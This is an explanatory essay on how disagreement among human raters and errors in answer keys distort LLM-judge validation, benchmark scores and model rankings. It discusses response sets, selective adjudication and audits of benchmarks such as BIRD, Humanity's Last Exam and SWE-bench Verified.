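Sometimes a single reviewer would accept more than one rating for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the criteria have several valid interpretations, so a person or a model could reasonably choose different ratings.

In the myeloma study, the AI system's answers differed at least partly from the settled reference answers on 115 of 469 questions. The haematologist judged both answers defensible in 39 of these cases, and judged the system right and the reference wrong in another 11. The haematologist knew how the system had performed, which could have influenced these judgements, but when another oncologist independently reclassified 46 of the cases, the two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67). So even after careful adjudication,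 a test that accepted only the reference answer would have marked dozens of defensible answers as wrong.

Most rating tasks hide this problem by making raters choose one rating. Guerdan and colleagues instead use response sets, in which each rater marks every rating they consider reasonable. A made-up example shows why this matters for choosing an LLM judge.

Suppose people label 100 chatbot replies as rude or not rude. Sixty are clear, but raters would accept either label for the 40 borderline ones, such as a reply that teases the user about a burnt dinner. When raters must choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and call all 40 "not rude". Judge X also calls all 40 "not rude" but mislabels 12 of the clear replies. Judge Y mislabels only three of the clear replies but calls 30 of the borderline ones rude.

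| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 48 | 57 |
| Matches people's forced choice on the 40 borderline replies | 40 | 10 |
| Score against forced choices | 88% | 67% |
| Score against response sets | 88% | 97% |

Forced choices make judge X look much better, although it makes four times as many real mistakes. It scores higher because it happens to resolve borderline cases the same way as the raters. Adjudication wouldn't help, since an arbiter who must pick one label for each borderline reply will also favour whichever judge leans the same way they do.

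Guerdan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in practice. They tested nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge selected using forced choices performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

Response sets don't make Y the best judge for every purpose. If a team wants to know how many replies its users would call rude, Y's count will be too high because it labels most borderline replies as rude. Raters can also accept too many labels. If a rater accepts both labels for every reply, any judge will score perfectly, so it helps to ask raters for a reason for each label they accept.

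Response sets can also show whether a disagreement needs settling. Suppose five reviewers vote three to two to pass an output. If the two who chose Fail would also accept Pass, evaluators can record Pass without overruling anybody. If each side would accept only its own label, no label suits all five, but a majority vote would still record Pass.

### Why uncertain labels flatter a judge

Disagreement among people can also make an LLM judge seem more like a human annotator than it is. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared a Claude model with human annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another. Across the whole dataset, the annotators agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, and the model agreed with their majority label at 0.72. From those figures alone, one might conclude that the model was as good as a person.

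The researchers grouped the items by how much the annotators agreed. On the most disputed items, the annotators' alpha was only 0.04, and the model's agreement with their majority was 0.37. On items where every annotator chose the same label, the model's agreement was 0.83, well short of perfect. The model seemed to match people overall because, on the disputed items, its agreement with the majority was high compared with the annotators' agreement with one another.

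Annotators agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, so their agreement isn't a fair target for the model. A new person would also sometimes differ from a unanimous group. It is still useful to know that the model missed some labels nobody had disputed, which an overall average hides. The models are old, but evaluators can also report a newer judge's performance separately for unanimous and disputed items if they have kept the individual labels.

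### Keeping the split and still making a decision

Several of these researchers want evaluators to keep the whole distribution of judgements instead of a single label. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, then publishing the ratings by outlook. Lin and colleagues propose that automated evaluators represent several expert views. The STABLEVAL scoring method similarly keeps the probability of each label, but it treats disagreement as uncertainty about one true label.

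The strongest reason to keep the distribution of psychiatrists' scores is that nobody can recover it from the final label. A crisis line developer may want to know what the most cautious psychiatrist thought, while a general chatbot developer may care more about whether users keep talking. Both can use the same ratings if they include each psychiatrist's score.

But someone still has to turn a distribution into a decision. A company has to release a model or hold it back, and a safety filter has to block a message or let it through. If evaluators report that 60% of experts passed a response and 40% failed it, but don't say how to act on that split, the choice falls to whoever reads the results, who may be a manager trying to meet a launch date.

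Suppose five clinicians each pass or fail 100 responses about self-harm, and a company will release the model only if at most 5% fail.

| Clinicians who failed the response | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| One | 10 |
| Two | 6 |
| Three or more | 4 |

If a response fails only when a majority of the clinicians fail it, the failure rate is 4% and the company can release the model. If two objections are enough, the rate is 10%, and if one is enough, it is 20%. A dataset of majority labels would show only the 4% rate. If the dataset includes every clinician's label, the company can see that its decision depends on which rule it uses, and it has to defend its choice of rule.

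Evaluators can therefore keep the distribution of judgements and still make a single decision, as long as they record the judgements first and apply a stated rule afterwards. The rule should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Jafari and colleagues recommend that a system act more conservatively or pass the case to a person when disagreement is high. That seems right for advice about overdoses, but they also note that a chatbot that escalates too readily may cut off supportive conversations with people who have little access to professional care.

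Some disagreements don't affect the decision. Reviewers who give an answer 4 and 5 out of 5 disagree about its quality, but both would probably release it. In the conversational data from Subasic and colleagues, an LLM judge using a two-point scale matched people's verdict on 93% of the items where all five annotators agreed, and on 75.5% of those where the winning score had only a plurality. Both rates are well above the judge's rates on a five-point scale. Some of that improvement is due to chance, because guesses match more often when there are only two options. But evaluators who need only a pass or fail can avoid some disagreements by using a two-point scale.

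A distribution can also look more complete than it is. If two of three psychiatrists pass a response, the share of all psychiatrists who would pass it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Their judgments also can't show how patients or carers would have judged the response. Some of the recorded disagreement will come from slips. Kraus and Kroll point out that even subjective tasks contain errors that don't reflect people's values. Evaluators should therefore correct slips, supply missing information and clarify the rubric before they treat the remaining disagreement as a difference of principle.

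### Publishing the dissent

Benchmark creators can publish their rulings together with a record of the disagreements, much as appeal courts often publish dissenting opinions with a binding judgment. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which proposes safety tests that depend on how models interpret language, describes one way to do this. An adjudicator first checks whether clearer instructions or more context would resolve a disagreement. If the safety policy and the linguistic criteria still support different labels, the published item includes the adjudicator's note on the conflict. If no stable ruling is possible, the item normally stays in the benchmark as an example of ambiguity.

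*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, uses a simpler version. For 57 of its 1,500 items, reviewers accepted the item as valid at one stage but found at the next that it didn't fit its intended category. A senior researcher examined all 57 and removed 21 whose questions missed the risk they were meant to test. The researcher kept the other 36, which were valid but could belong to more than one category, and flagged them in the data.

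A flag on ambiguous items lets users exclude them and see whether their results change. A written dissent is more useful because it includes the reason for the disagreement. For example, one of the psychiatrists' disputed responses might be labeled a Fail under a policy that requires an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. The dissent would note that one psychiatrist would have passed the response because it recommended professional help. A health service with a different policy could then change the label without hiring three more psychiatrists.

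Writing a dissent takes more work than publishing a label, so it makes sense to reserve dissents for disputes that remain after errors are corrected and could affect a decision. Reviewers may also hesitate to dissent if readers can identify them, which is easy on a panel of three. Reporting views by the standard reviewers applied, instead of by name, reduces this risk, though not by much if each standard has only one supporter.

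A developer whose model fails could also use the dissents to argue that the failures don't count. Evaluators can limit this by setting the decision rule before anyone sees the model's results. A developer that then wants to use the dissenting standard has to apply it to every model in the comparison, including those that passed under the original rule.

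## How adjudicated labels change model scores and rankings

A developer who disputes a model's failures wants reviewers to recheck the outputs where the model and the reference labels conflict. This selective adjudication can make the model's score less accurate even though it makes the labels more accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes.

### Why reviewing only the conflicts inflates a score

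Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The reference labels are wrong on 80 questions, and the model makes the same mistake on 30 of those.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The model matches the reference on 880 of 1,000 questions, so its measured accuracy is 88%. A perfect arbiter reviews the 120 conflicts and corrects the 50 labels that were wrong. Measured accuracy rises to 93%, three points above the model's true accuracy of 90%. The gap comes from 30 questions on which the model and the reference give the same wrong answer. The arbiter reviews only conflicts, so these answers still count as correct.

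The arbiter has improved the labels from 92% to 97% correct, yet the score has gone from two points too low to three points too high. If r is the share of reference labels that are wrong, and s is the share of questions on which the model and the reference are both wrong, then:

measured accuracy before review = true accuracy − (r − s) + s

measured accuracy after review = true accuracy + s

Before the review, the model loses credit when it is right and the reference is wrong, and gains credit when both make the same error. These effects partly cancel out. Reviewing the cases where the model and the reference disagree restores the lost credit, but the shared errors are still scored as correct.

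With a single model, such a review can never lower the score, because every conflict already counts against the model. Even an arbiter who tossed a coin would raise the score to about 94% in this example, while making the labels slightly worse (91% correct). A higher score after the review is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the old labels were unfair.

By checking a random sample of the agreed items, an arbiter can correct the score as well as find shared errors. If the arbiter checked 200 of the 880, they would find about seven errors. That implies about 31 shared errors in all, which brings the estimated accuracy back down to 89.9%. But the sample has to be fairly large, because seven errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 7%, and so with a model accuracy of about 87% to 91.5%.

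### A hallucination benchmark whose scores rose

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, the hallucination-detection study with the five-way vote, relies on this kind of selective review. It covers two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235) and SummEval (1,600). The labels record whether a summary contains anything its article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. Two of the researchers adjudicated all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They assumed the rulings on the other 142 would have followed the same pattern.

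| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | 91.0% (estimate) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | 90.7% (estimate) |

When two models are involved, adjudication can lower one model's accuracy, because an item goes to review even if only the other model disputes its label. The published percentages imply that GPT gained credit for 16 QAGS-C summaries and lost it for six, while Gemini gained credit for 21 and lost it for one. On the six that GPT lost, it had agreed with the original label, but Gemini had disputed it and the adjudicators sided with Gemini. GPT's score would have fallen if the adjudicators had upheld the original label in all 21 cases where both models disputed it.

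The SummEval estimates can't all be right. The two models and the label reportedly all agree on 92.4% of summaries after adjudication, so each model's accuracy must be at least 92.4%, but the table lists a lower figure for both. In the detailed results, GPT matched 65 of the final labels on the 100 summaries that the adjudicators reviewed, and Gemini matched 82. If the other conflicts followed the same pattern, GPT would score about 95% and Gemini about 97%, reversing their original order. This estimate is rough because the first 100 cases aren't a random sample.

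The QAGS-C figures are consistent, but they don't show that the old labels underestimated the models by that much. The adjudicators had seen the models' reasons, so anchoring may explain some of their rulings. They sided with the models in 15 of the 21 QAGS-C cases where both models disagreed with the old label, and in 55 of 63 such cases in SummEval.

The adjudicators may also have applied a different standard. Using their own definitions, they found hallucinations in 34 of the 41 disputed QAGS-C summaries. Some of the original annotators may have noticed the same details and considered them harmless.

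The five-way vote counted the models' own verdicts towards the labels used to score them, but this probably had less effect than the other problems. The adjudicators agreed before any discussion on 36 of the 41 cases in QAGS-C and 83 of the 100 in SummEval, so the vote could have decided at most five labels in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval. A bigger problem is that nobody reviewed the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which both models matched the original label. To find out whether the benchmark underestimates models, adjudicators would need to judge a mixture of disputed and undisputed summaries without seeing any earlier verdicts.

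### When corrections leave the ranking alone

Many people who read a benchmark care more about which system is best than about the exact scores. A correction changes the order of two systems only if it helps one more than the other:

new lead = old lead + (leader's net gain − rival's net gain)

Thousands of corrections can leave a ranking intact if they affect every system about equally, while a handful can reverse a close result.

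*LONGBANANA* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this at each stage of a long review process. In its benchmark, image generators have to combine details from about 32 reference pictures. People scored ten generation set-ups on 4,670 checklist items, such as whether a picture contains exactly two handbags, producing 46,700 labels.

| Stage | Labels changed | Largest score change | Kendall's tau between rankings |
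|---|---|---|---|
| Second review | 4.5% | 2.8 points | 0.96 |
| Expert adjudication | 1.8% | 1.4 points | 0.99 |
| Final audit | 1.3% | 0.9 points | 1.00 |
| First labels to final labels | 5.7% | 3.1 points | 0.95 |

The final audit changed no ranks, and the same set-up came first at every stage. Ten set-ups make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means that about one pair changed order over the whole process.

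These results are what we would expect if the labeling errors were scattered. Each set-up's score averages thousands of labels, so a few hundred corrections spread across all ten set-ups mostly cancel out. Some errors probably remain. A random audit found that 3.34% of 5,604 labels were wrong, which suggests about 1,560 errors in the full set, but the audit and follow-up checks corrected only about 600. The ranking could stay the same after another round of similar corrections, but these figures don't measure any bias that all the reviewers share.

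Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found only a small shift. *KnowVis*, their paper, tests whether generated images get facts right, such as how a convex lens bends light, and uses a Gemini model as the judge. When people corrected the judge's errors on 50 images from five generators, the second- and third-ranked generators swapped places and the top one stayed the same.

This is weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because the 50 images average only ten per generator, and with ten images a single overturned verdict moves a generator's score by ten points. The swap is also no larger than the changes that come from rerunning the judge. Yu and colleagues ran the same judge again on a larger set with ten generators, and the correlation between the two rankings implies that four of the 45 pairs of generators changed order without any human correction.

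### An audit that reordered text-to-SQL agents

BIRD is a popular test of text-to-SQL agents, which turn a question in plain English into a database query. An agent gets credit if its query returns the same result as the annotators' query. BIRD's annotators worked without seeing each other's queries, and experts then reviewed their work. Even so, Jin, Zhu and colleagues found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in one part of the benchmark (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026).

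One question, for example, asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotators used the enrolment figure for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. An agent that took the question literally could lose credit for a correct answer.

An AI reviewer looked for such errors by running trial queries on the database, and wrote a report on each example. Two researchers separately checked every example it flagged, and a group of four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. The researchers had the AI's reports while checking, so they may have accepted some false alarms. But they rejected 46 of its 274 flags, which is good evidence that they weren't simply approving whatever it flagged.

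To measure the effect on agents, Jin and colleagues then randomly sampled 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development examples, corrected 48 of those 100, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions.

| Agent | Rank on original examples | Rank on corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
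| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The corrections moved the 16 agents by an average of five places in the ranking. GSR fell nine places even though its accuracy rose slightly, because most of the others gained much more. The original ranking on the 100 examples closely resembled the ranking on the full development set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings on the same 100 examples was only 0.32.

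CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. On 12 of the examples where it gained credit, the experts had changed only the annotators' query, and in 11 of these CHESS's original answer already matched the corrected one. On five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five and received credit for it. Correcting those two labels gave credit to CHESS and took it away from SFT CodeS-15B, whose overall accuracy fell from 56% to 52%.

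This audit, unlike a review of one model's disputed answers, also covered examples on which the agents had been marked correct, so agents could lose credit as well as gain it. On average, an agent gained credit on 16.4 examples and lost it on 8.0.

Wrong answers in the key explain only part of the reordering. Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17, so the second test was somewhat different. When people corrected only the queries, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one. Clearer questions evidently account for much of the change. Each example counts for a full percentage point, so small differences between neighbouring agents mean little.

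The corrected labels may contain errors too. On the 498 examples, the AI reviewer missed 23 of the 161 errors an earlier team of auditors had reported. The process for correcting the 100 examples accepts anything the AI reviewer passes, so a person may never have looked at some of the remaining errors.

### Rescoring the same answers

Running the models again makes it hard to separate the effect of better labels from the effect of clearer questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) avoids this problem by saving each model's answers and marking them again. The paper covers benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax instructions, to particular cases. Its audit relied on running the benchmarks' code and on readings by language models, without domain experts, so it is not human adjudication, but it shows clearly how a correction affects scores.

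In one tax test, the program that produced the answer key didn't apply an instruction to enter zero whenever a subtraction gave a negative result. Fixing this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Each of the three models then had 15 to 25 more answers marked correct, and their ranking stayed the same. Gemma 4 31B gained the most, which cut Haiku 5.5's lead over it from 14 answers to 4.

In another tax test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a separate error in how the program marked answers of zero, the models' scores rose from eight or nine correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and their ranking changed. Having experts review the reference answers would not have corrected the scores, because the errors were in the scoring program.

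Corrections can also lower scores. The scoring program for a third test, ConditionalQA, left out any question for which a model gave no valid answer. When Xiao and Cai counted the missing answers as wrong, Gemma fell from 58.0% to 47.2%, while Haiku, which had answered everything, stayed at 58.6%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. A team should therefore test its scoring program on a few answers with known marks before paying for adjudication.

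### Auditing the questions that models fail

Auditors with little time often start with the questions that most models get wrong. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for a bioengineering benchmark with 380 multiple-choice questions in *BioEVAL*. They took the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and the 20 easiest, which every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 research groups reviewed them in one shuffled list, without knowing which questions were hard or easy for the models.

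The experts recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions but only five of the 20 easiest. They often cited ambiguous wording, vague phrases such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. Widespread failure is thus a good sign that a question needs checking. But a review of only the models' failures would have missed the five easy questions, because every model had matched the answer key on them.

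Ye and colleagues excluded all 21 questions from their reported scores, which can raise a score noticeably. For example, a model that gets 90% on the remaining 359 questions but missed all 16 of the withdrawn hard ones would have scored about 86% on the original 380. The higher score is fair if the withdrawn questions had no single right answer.

The ranking probably depends more on the 340 questions that the experts didn't review. Questions that every model answers correctly don't affect the ranking, and those that almost every model misses affect it very little. To check a ranking, auditors should also review questions that some models pass and others fail.

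*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a model, Claude Opus 5.5, rather than human adjudicators to audit medical exam questions. The model examined the answer keys of 107 questions that all 12 tested models had missed and 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the first set and 60 of the second. Removing all 125 questions did not change the ranking of the 12 models.

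The first 65 questions couldn't have changed the order, since every model had missed them. The other 60 could have, which makes the result more informative, but no clinician confirmed that their keys were faulty. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. The keys to those questions could be mistaken, but Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that models trained on similar data can also share a mistake. The audit produced a useful list of questions for doctors to examine, but it shouldn't be counted as human adjudication.

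### Revising Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic fields. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several language models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed without changes.

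For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose from these or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, and each has a note on why it is in doubt and what kind of expert might resolve it.

The eight models in the study scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. The two figures are consistent if such questions make up about a quarter of the questions scored and scores on the rest barely changed.

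Much of this increase probably corrects scores that were too low, since a model can't reliably give the expected answer when that answer is wrong. But, as with the text-to-SQL audit, the revisions also made questions clearer. Models helped identify suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs, so the new answers may favour those that models usually give. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by leaving the decisions to people. They could measure it by having experts who haven't seen any model's output solve a random sample of the revised questions.

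Keeping the uncertain questions separate was a good choice. They make up 28% of the exam, and assigning an answer to each would have made the benchmark look complete but added many labels that nobody could justify.

### What the original reviewers missed

SWE-bench gives models real problems from software projects and uses automatic tests to check their solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers reviewed each one, and OpenAI excluded a problem if any reviewer reported a serious fault. It then selected 500 of the remaining problems to form SWE-bench Verified.

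This strict screening still missed many faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The audit covered 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

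The developers probably missed these faults because they had to imagine every valid solution that a test might reject. By 2026, reviewers could look at working solutions that had failed the test. This is a good reason to audit a benchmark again after running stronger models on it.

Faulty tests can also reward memorisation. Suppose a test requires a specific function name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem independently will probably fail, while one that has memorised the original solution from its training data will pass, so the benchmark would rank it higher.

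In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that human experts had already solved. Several of the model's answers seemed wrong at first because they differed from the experts' solutions, which turned out to contain errors. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. With 50 questions, each correction changes the score by two percentage points.

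Answers that match a mistaken solution get less scrutiny, so this kind of correction can also inflate a score. The bias is probably much smaller than in the yes-or-no example, though. When there are only two possible answers, a model and a reference label that are both wrong must agree. In a long calculation, two different mistakes rarely lead to the same result, so most errors in the key will conflict with the model's answer. The main exceptions are mistakes with a common source, such as a wrong factor that the physicist and the model took from the same textbook.
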